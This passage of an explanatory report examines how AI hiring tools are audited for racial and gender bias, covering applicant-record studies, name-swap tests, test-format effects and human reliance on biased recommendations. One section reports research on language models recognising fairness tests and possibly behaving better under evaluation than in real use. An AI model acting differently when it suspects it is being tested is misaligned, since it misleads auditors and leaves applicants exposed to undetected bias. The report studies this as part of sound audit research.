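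Pooling applicants across positions can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single position. Suppose a tool accepts 70% of applicants from every group for one job and 30% for another. If 80% of white applicants apply for the first job and 80% of Black applicants apply for the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 62% for white applicants and 38% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.61.

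For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position. The worked example in New York City's audit rules appears to merge all the positions. However, small positions don't have enough applicants to test separately. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, so the 10.6% describes only the other 772.

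### Why an earlier audit passed the same vendor

In 2020 pymetrics paid for an outside audit of its software. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that, to help protect the audit's independence, pymetrics paid the money as a grant to Northeastern University before seeing the findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

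The auditors checked whether pymetrics tested its models for adverse impact before using them. Pymetrics tested each model on a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 past players of its games, with equal proportions from each racial group. A model had to pass the four-fifths rule on this group before pymetrics could release it. The auditors tried to get a biased model past the test by feeding in manipulated training data, but failed. They also found that a data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions for each model, which a colleague then reviewed. They concluded that pymetrics had passed.

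Both studies can be right, because a model that selects demographic groups at equal rates from a large, balanced reference group may select them at very unequal rates from the applicants for a particular finance job. Wilson and colleagues warned that the reference group might not represent real job-seekers, and said that pymetrics dealt with this by retesting its models on actual applicants and replacing those that failed. The audit did not cover this retesting, and neither study establishes whether it identified the models behind the 82 flagged positions.

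The audited models scored applicants on how they played games and did not receive anyone's race, so two people who played identically would get the same score. Any racial gap in scores therefore has to come from differences in how groups played and the weight the model gave to those differences. In the one client dataset that Wilson and colleagues examined closely, men and women differed significantly on 19 of 64 measures of play, and racial groups differed in 17.5% of the comparisons between them.

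### Applicants rejected everywhere

About 534,000 people in the pymetrics data applied to more than one position. Of those who applied to four, 10% were recommended for none, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. On average, pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications. If decisions were independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them (0.418⁴), as would about 0.02% of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful estimate using each position's own rejection rate, and also found far more people rejected from every position than chance predicts.

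The 4% figure gets the most attention but is based on the least data. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so it describes about 21 people. The 10% figure is much more reliable because 35,712 people applied to four positions.

One reason for the pattern is that pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. If someone applied to five employers in that time, all five models would score largely the same play, even though she might think she had five separate chances. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, although few people applied to two employers that shared a model. Fortune (2026) reports that co-author Kathleen Creel said a dominant vendor's quirks can spread across a whole sector. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

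Bommasani and colleagues checked whether ordinary hiring produces the same pattern by looking at Kline and colleagues' experiment with invented applicants. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every employer was about what would be expected if employers decided independently. The researchers conclude that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

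This comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented applicants, unlike real ones, had no lasting strengths or weaknesses. Their résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, and the researchers counted several résumés as one applicant if they shared a name and certain other details, such as a club. Recruiters working independently might all reject the same poorly qualified real person, so some excess over chance would appear even if every employer used a different vendor. A better comparison would follow the same real people through employers with different tools.

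The researchers also tested whether some people failed because they suited no job at all. They had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through its models, and got results for 939 people and 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 models. In a more realistic version of the test, applicants tried only models connected, through shared applicants, to the ones that had originally screened them. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. But 84% of the applicants in the data applied only once.

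### Gaps in the pymetrics records

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Many were probably never asked, because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, and pymetrics told its earlier auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to be underestimates because of the missing data. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race played differently from those who didn't.

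The racial categories are also American, though many of the applicants were not. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States and 7% in India. More than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. If a position's "Asian" applicants were mostly Indian and its "white" applicants mostly British, a gap between the two groups might reflect nationality, language or familiarity with this kind of game.

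The records don't include job performance, so they can't show whether the people pymetrics rejected would have been good employees, or whether an equally accurate model with smaller gaps was available. An employer might be able to justify some of the 82 gaps in court. The study also had no data on whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools, so it can't establish Stanford HAI's claim that the tools "increase racial bias".

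The data also end in December 2022, before employers began using today's language models. The pymetrics models were small statistical classifiers that did not use résumés as input, so their gaps are weak evidence of how large the gaps would be in a language model that screens résumés.

### A vendor compares its own model with language models

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models the résumés of real applicants and compared the models with Match Score, a hiring model made by Eightfold. All four authors work for Eightfold, which has a commercial interest in showing that employers should buy a specialized tool.

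The researchers took about 10,000 pairs of applicants and jobs from 2023 and 2024 and removed names, locations and contact details. Each model scored how well the applicant fitted the job, and they counted a score at or above that model's median as a selection. They judged accuracy by whether the employer later offered the applicant an on-site interview or a job.

Match Score was more accurate than the language models. It would score a randomly chosen successful applicant higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. It also had the most equal selection rates by race. Its lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.96, while the language models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. GPT-4o had more equal selection rates by gender, with an impact ratio of 0.997 compared with 0.933 for Match Score.

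| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Native American | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |

The two language models have low ratios mainly because they select Asian applicants at high rates. The ratio of Black to white selection rates is 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, that of Native American to Asian applicants, is 0.77 with a margin of error of 0.07, so the true ratio could be above 0.8.

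Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the differences to bias within the language models, but their data can't establish this because the applicants were not matched. The models saw no names, so the gaps must come from the rest of the résumé, which may contain cues to ethnicity but also reflects real differences in skills and experience. The selection rates also pool many employers and roles, so Match Score's nearly equal rates could hide gaps in particular jobs, as the pooled pymetrics figures did.

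The accuracy result may also be inflated. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they chose whom to interview, the ratings would have partly influenced the decisions they were used to predict. The paper doesn't address this possibility. A fairer test would use applicants whom recruiters had assessed without seeing any score.

### How people respond to biased recommendations

Experiments provide good evidence that AI recommendations influence the people who read them. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues (not the team that audited pymetrics) asked 528 Americans to screen résumés with help from a simulated AI. The participants came from an online research platform and were not professional recruiters.

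In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés. Two were from white men and two were from Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with only one of those groups appearing per round. These four applicants were equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships, such as a role in a Black student association, signaled race. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who rejected the unqualified applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

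The first round had no AI. In the next three, the AI was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The severely biased version recommended only white applicants or only applicants from the other group. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three real embedding models had favored white applicants in a simulation, and reversed it for some participants. They analyzed 1,526 decisions, after removing rounds in which someone chose the unqualified applicant and rounds affected by an error in the recommendations.

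The table shows how often the AI and the participants favored white applicants:

| AI recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favored white applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely favored white applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
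| Moderately favored the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favored the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants followed the moderately biased AI almost exactly, whichever group it favored. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still followed it about nine times in ten for high-status jobs. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices. They were about 45 percentage points less likely to favor white applicants when the AI severely favored the other group for high-status jobs than when they had no AI.

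Experience with hiring did not seem to protect people, although the researchers tested this only in an exploratory analysis. They also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés. This appeared to make their choices about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the direct comparisons between taking the test first and screening first was statistically significant, so the benefit is uncertain.

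These results probably overstate how closely professional recruiters follow a tool. The four serious applicants were equally good, so participants could save time by following the AI without choosing a worse applicant. A recruiter who has to work with the people she selects might overrule a recommendation if one applicant were clearly better. But employers often have many similar applicants for each interview, and the study by Wilson and colleagues is a strong reason not to count on a human reviewer to remove a tool's bias in such cases.

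### What records reveal and what they leave confounded

Applicant records revealed gaps in the pymetrics data that a name test could not have found. They also show how many people a gap affects, given the job's actual applicants and the employer's actual cutoff. Auditors can also use them to follow one person across employers, which matters in cases like *Mobley v. Workday*.

Records are much less useful for finding the cause of a gap. If a tool recommends 40% of Nigerian applicants for an accounting job and 60% of British ones, it may be undervaluing Nigerian degrees, or a recruitment drive at one British university may have brought in unusually strong British applicants. Adjusting for experience and degrees helps only if the records describe them accurately, and it can hide bias if the tool wrongly marks down a Lagos degree.

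An auditor with access to the model can learn more by rerunning real applications through it. For the accounting job, the auditor could change only the university on each Nigerian applicant's résumé and see how much of the 20-point gap disappears. The auditor could also retrain a pymetrics model without one gameplay measure, then check both the gap and the accuracy. Either test could identify what produces the gap, but deciding whether the tool should use that information requires evidence of job performance.

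## What tests with invented applicants cannot show

Suppose an auditor gives a language model matched résumés and finds that Nigerian names lower the scores. An employer that uses the model might conclude that its hiring process discriminates against Nigerians. If the auditor finds no gap, the employer might conclude that its process is fair. Neither conclusion follows from the test alone, because both need four further premises:

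1. The result reflects the cue and not the form of the test.
2. The model behaves in use as it does under test.
3. The invented applicants resemble the people who actually apply.
4. The model alone determines who gets through.

### A bias that changed direction with the question

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) argues that the form of the test could explain why researchers have found opposite biases in the same models. Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and gave them to 14 models under names that suggested different races and genders. The models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them.

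The models rated Asian claimants 0.05 points higher than white ones but ranked them 0.067 positions lower. These effects are tiny, but an auditor who used only ratings would have reported the opposite bias from one who used only rankings. Black claimants had a 0.09-point advantage in the ratings but no clear advantage or disadvantage in the rankings.

The models divided money more evenly when the comparison was obvious. When the appeals in a prompt were identical except for the names, the typical model split the money equally every time, and the average gap between races was $36. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different story and rotating the names among the stories. Equal splits became rare, and the average gap rose to $121.

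Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favored, so a model that ignores names but responds to differences between stories will still show some gap by chance. A model that always splits the money equally will show none.

### Testing the reversal in hiring

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, and three proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each domain, they put 40 names on 12 base applications and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. They planned 36 contrasts, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men, in each domain and response format. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple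 comparisons.

The hiring results for Black applicants compared with white ones were:

| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Shortlisting decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Ranking, original sample | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |
| Ranking, enlarged sample | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to 0.060 |

The disparities that Vohra and Ravikiran planted in the triage rankings offer limited reassurance that the test could have detected a real gap. The smallest disparity the analysis clearly detected was 0.25 standard deviations, while Lukk found a ranking penalty of only about 0.06.

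The equivalence bounds are stronger evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's effects as their margins, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 positions. The hiring data rule out a rating difference larger than 0.084 points. The original rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions, so they added 600 lists per model and could then rule out a penalty larger than 0.052. They disclose that they added the lists after seeing the first estimate. The ranking tests for lending and triage remained too imprecise.

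Another difference between the two studies weakens the comparison. Lukk's clearest reversal was for Asian claimants, but Vohra and Ravikiran chose Black applicants for their main test and for the enlarged ranking sample. For Asian applicants in hiring, they estimated almost no difference between formats, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations. A reversal as large as Lukk's would fall well within that interval.

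Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed tied ranks, which the earlier ranking tests did not. When they gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models, both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. They therefore provide good evidence against a ranking penalty for Black names in hiring, but they have not shown that the form of the question doesn't matter.

### Ties, list positions and uneven samples

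All five models gave equal ranks to résumés that differed only in the race suggested by the name, or only in a hobby or neighborhood. The instructions allowed equal ranks for applications of equal priority, so a tie doesn't show which applicant the model would rank higher if their résumés also differed in other ways, as they do in any real pool.

Lukk had reason to think that equal treatment was specific to race and gender, because the models rarely split money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the hardship. But that cause is relevant to an appeal for aid. A hobby is a better comparison for a name, because it is irrelevant to most jobs.

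An applicant's place in the list affected the ranking. In the disguised lists, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender in the same rankings was 0.049, although the difference between the two could be due to chance.

A résumé's label, as well as its position, can affect whether a model picks it. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that did best when the matching résumé came first. When the researchers shuffled the labels, they found that this was largely because the model tended to pick the résumé labelled "A". A redesigned version was much less sensitive to position.

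An auditor can cancel order effects by rotating applicants through every position, but a deployed tool may list them by arrival time, by an earlier score or alphabetically. In an alphabetical list, Adeyemi always comes before Wright, so groups whose surnames cluster early in the alphabet could gain if the tool favors applicants listed first. A test that rotates positions measures the effect of the name correctly but misses this source of unequal treatment.

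A mistake in how the test pairs names with résumés can also produce a gap. After rewording their instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran saw a false 0.32-point penalty for Black names. Their pairing pattern never combined some names with some résumés, which left Black names on weaker ones. For example, if an auditor pairs 12 résumés with 40 names in rotation, the first résumé is paired with names 1, 13, 25, 37 and 9, but never with name 2. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same résumés, the penalty shrank to 0.01 points.

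These problems make it risky to choose a model by its score on one fairness test. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten tests of occupational gender bias to ten models. Eight of the tests detected bias, but they agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased. On forced-choice tests, the models mostly favored women, while in freely written text they mostly followed traditional stereotypes. Each test had only 12 to 40 items, so the study could have missed weak agreement between them.

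The best remedy is to test the tool in the employer's own decision format and at least one other, rotate the order of the résumés, and check that every group's names appear on equally strong ones. This can show whether a gap between groups depends on the format, but it can't predict the results in an untested format, because researchers don't know why ratings and rankings sometimes disagree.

### Whether the model recognizes the test

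A model that recognizes a fairness test may behave better during the test than in actual use. To find out whether models recognize such tests, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. They asked once with a list of possible purposes and once as an open question.

| Type of request | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
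|---|---|---|
| Identical résumés, different racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Identical résumés, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different résumés, different racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different résumés, same racial group | 74% | 5% |

The models recognize the standard test with identical résumés. It is harder to tell whether they recognize the disguised lists as tests, because their answers depend on how the researcher asks. When the purposes offered included a fairness test, models chose it for about three-quarters of the lists that compared no racial groups. The open question avoids suggesting the answer, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

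Recognizing a test is a problem only if it changes the model's decision, and the ties can't show whether it does. Every list that the models could easily recognize as a test also contained identical résumés, which are reason enough for a tie. Lukk accepts that the models may have split money equally because they detected the test, because they had learned the response from similar fairness benchmarks, or because treating equal claims equally is correct.

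*Value Leakage* (2026) reports more direct evidence from a task unrelated to hiring. When the researchers added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, the bias they were measuring fell sharply in almost all models. Without the note, most models showed little sign of suspecting a test. The researchers argue that hidden suspicion therefore can't explain much of the models' ordinary behavior, since a model that already knew it was being tested would not have reacted to the note. This argument is reasonable, although a note could also turn a faint suspicion into certainty. The experiment suggests that a hiring audit could understate bias if models can easily tell it is a test.

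Test conditions can also differ from conditions of use, whether or not a model recognizes the test. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly tested models with reasoning turned off. When they turned it on for two models, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, while the models recognized the test about as often as before.

*Minimal But Conditional* describes an attempt to provoke bias in three models by using weaker applicants, a more casual prompt, and language about cultural fit. Race and gender bias stayed very small. That is more reassuring than a single clean result, but Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points after adding similar company details to their prompts. An auditor can't assume a model that passes one stress test will pass another.

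An auditor can make a test much less obvious by replaying batches of real past applications and changing one applicant's name in each batch. The model then receives ordinary applications in the employer's usual format, with the employer's prompt. The model may still detect the test, and the method requires access to applicants' personal data. If the employer rewrites the prompt or turns reasoning on, the auditor has to repeat the test.

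### How real applicants differ from invented ones

A test that puts a Nigerian name on a British résumé represents applicants with Nigerian names who grew up in Britain and whose résumés look like everyone else's. It reveals almost nothing about how a hiring tool treats applicants who moved from Nigeria. Someone applying for an accounting job in Manchester may have trained in Lagos, worked for firms a British recruiter has never heard of, spent months moving country, and then taken a more junior job than the one they left. They may also describe their work in the style that Nigerian employers expect.

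Tests with invented applicants are limited because the auditor holds everything but the name fixed in order to identify a cause. Gaebler and colleagues say such tests typically give a conservative measure of disparate impact. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious cues from real teaching applications, the selection rates of different groups hardly changed relative to one another, and models could still infer the applicants' race and gender. The remaining disparities could reflect real differences in qualifications, or the influence on the model of details that the researchers had not removed.

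Many invented résumés also differ from real ones because a language model wrote them. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 525 generated résumés and 1,175 from a public dataset. After they changed the name, a résumé near the top of a ranking dropped out in about 32% of cases with generated résumés and 25% with the others. The rate was probably higher for generated résumés because they resembled each other more closely. An audit that relies on generated applicants may therefore exaggerate how often a name would change a real shortlist.

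A model that wrote the résumés may also rate its own style more highly. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a check for this in which a model chooses between two summaries of the same person's career, one of which it wrote. People can also review the résumés. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts whether the original and altered résumés in their test suited the jobs, and reported an average agreement score of 81%. Neither check would make the mix of invented applicants match that of real applicants.

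### Separating qualifications from proxies

For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to create a more realistic mix of applicants. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, combining age, race, gender, education and home state as they occur together in a US population survey. They estimated years of experience from a second survey and drew names from official records. If women in an occupation tend to have less experience than men, the résumés reproduce that difference.

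A gap in scores between men and women can then arise in several ways, and Yu and colleagues split it into parts:

total gap = effect through qualifications + effect through proxies + direct effect

The direct effect is the part of the gap in average scores that isn't explained by qualifications (education and experience) or proxies (name and home state). Suppose a model gives men an average of 74 and comparable women an average of 70. If giving the women the men's typical education and experience would raise their average by 3 points, and giving them the men's typical names and home states would raise it by another 0.8, the direct effect is the remaining 0.2 points. The result can depend on which change comes first, so Yu and colleagues average the results from both orders.

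They tested four models on each combination of occupation, résumé format and characteristic (gender or race), which gave 120 cases:

- In 53 cases, qualifications and proxies both had significant effects.
- In 6 cases, only qualifications did.
- In 6 cases, only proxies did.
- In 6 cases, the direct effect and the other effects canceled out, so the total gap was close to zero.

An auditor would have found nothing in the last group by comparing only average scores, and would have missed the effect of qualifications by changing only names.

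Yu and colleagues report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé had no photograph and didn't state the applicant's race or gender, a finding that is hard to interpret. They take it to mean that the models inferred the characteristic from names or education levels and used it. But a model can infer the characteristic only from what is on the page, so the effect must pass through details that the analysis didn't fully capture. The researchers grouped variables that had many categories, probably including first names, so part of the effect they call direct may come from the names themselves. Their separation of qualifications from everything else is easier to trust than their separation of proxies from direct effects.

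Distinguishing qualifications from proxies doesn't settle whether a gap is lawful either. A gap that arises from differences in experience can still be unlawful disparate impact if the job doesn't need that much experience, and Yu and colleagues accept that the right classification depends on the job and the country.

The invented résumés also describe people who already hold jobs in an occupation, not everyone who applies for one. Because the schools are fictional and the data are American, the current method can't show how a tool treats a degree from Lagos. Researchers could build similar datasets from European labor surveys, but an employer with enough applications of its own would do better to analyze those.

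### Sensitivity to formatting and typing errors

Résumés in a name test share the same layout, but real applicants' layouts vary. Seshadri and colleagues tested how much this matters with four embedding models that ranked résumés against job postings. When they changed an applicant's name to one from another race or gender, 46% of the résumés in the top five fell out of it. Changing it to another name from the same group had a similar effect. When they replaced line breaks with spaces, one model, mistral-embed, dropped 73% of its top five.

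Most of the drops out of the top five after a name change come from instability in the ranking, not ethnic or gender bias. Any résumé in the top five is there partly by luck, so almost any change is more likely to lower its rank than to raise it. It is better evidence of bias if a change has a larger effect in one direction than in the other. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the generated résumés in the top five, compared with 28% for the reverse.

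A tool whose rankings change with résumé formatting can still harm a group whose members format their résumés differently. A German applicant who follows German conventions, or someone who converts a file from an old word processor, could rank lower. A test that changes only the applicant's name would not detect this, because both versions of the résumé have the same layout.

The auditor can reformat every real application into several standard layouts and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the employer can convert all applications to one layout before scoring them. This corrects for differences in spacing and line breaks, but not in what people from each country choose to include.

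### Screeners that seem fair because they judge poorly

A screener that gives everyone about the same score will have no gap between groups. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, calls this an "illusion of neutrality". Webster tested the free versions of eight AI chat services, first by changing the names on résumés and then by submitting résumés for the wrong jobs. The table shows how the fast versions of two services scored three résumés for a job as a human-resources manager:

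| Applicant's background | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Call-center management in banking | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

Webster also wrote a résumé for a restaurant worker that included finance terms from conversations the applicant had overheard. For a finance director job, Grok scored the résumé 92 and ChatGPT scored it 9. Grok had been among the least biased services in the name test, and Webster concludes that Grok seemed fair because it wasn't really evaluating anyone.

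That explanation is plausible for Grok, but one service is not enough to establish a general link between poor judgment and apparent fairness. In the first experiment, Grok gave different scores to three applicants for three different jobs, so it was not completely insensitive. A screener can also be both biased and bad at judging applicants. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of fairness if the screener also fails to separate qualified applicants from unqualified ones. An employer that switched to a more discerning model could not assume the gap would stay small.

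The remedy is to test competence and bias on the same tool, for example with the pairs of unequally qualified applicants in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. But telling a waiter from a finance director is much easier than predicting which of two qualified accountants will do better work. Employers need a tool that can make the second judgment, and invented applicants can't provide evidence that it does because they never do the job.

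### From a model's score to a hiring decision

An audit of a bare language model may not apply to a product that uses it, because the product adds a parser, filters, a prompt, a cutoff and sometimes several models. In Webster's test, even two versions of Google's Gemini gave the same underqualified applicant scores that differed by nearly 30 points on average. For Eightfold, Anzenberg and colleagues compared the company's hiring model with general language models and found different selection rates on the same résumés, although they had a commercial interest in the result.

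Some technical changes matter less. When Vohra and Ravikiran had the models submit hiring decisions through a software function instead of writing a number, they found no significant gap either way. But the interval for the shortlisting gap ran from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so this test can't rule out a modest effect.

Steps outside the model can matter more than the model itself. If the six-month rule removes the accountant from Lagos before the model reads her application, even a perfectly fair model can't help her. Conversely, a model may give lower scores to applicants with Nigerian names without affecting anyone's chances, if the employer interviews every applicant.

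Small gaps can also build up across stages. Suppose a hiring process has three stages, each of which passes 50% of the remaining white applicants and 45% of the remaining Black applicants. The impact ratio at every stage is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. By the end, 12.5% of white applicants and 9.1% of Black applicants are left, a ratio of 0.73.

Seshadri and colleagues studied two such stages, a ranking and then a written summary for the recruiter. The summaries differed significantly by race in up to 20% of comparisons, on measures such as tone and readability. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that the factual parts of summaries are stable when the name changes and that bias is concentrated in the evaluative parts. A vendor could therefore pass an audit by submitting only the factual parts. Recruiters may also act on a biased evaluation, as participants in Wilson and colleagues'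 experiment did with biased recommendations.

Testing the whole product is the best remedy. The auditor submits matched applications to a separate copy with the employer's filters and settings, and records what happens at each stage. One measure isn't enough, as Yashwant and colleagues' test of a complete ranking system illustrates. Cues barely changed applicants' scores or places on the shortlist, but some applicants' ranks moved enough to produce borderline results. The unaltered baseline also produced one, so a borderline result is a reason to investigate, not proof of bias.

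Even a test of the whole product covers only one employer's settings at one time. It doesn't include the recruiter's decision unless recruiters take part without knowing which applications are invented. It also begins when an application arrives, so it can't detect discrimination that affected who saw the advertisement, heard about the job from a friend, or decided not to apply.
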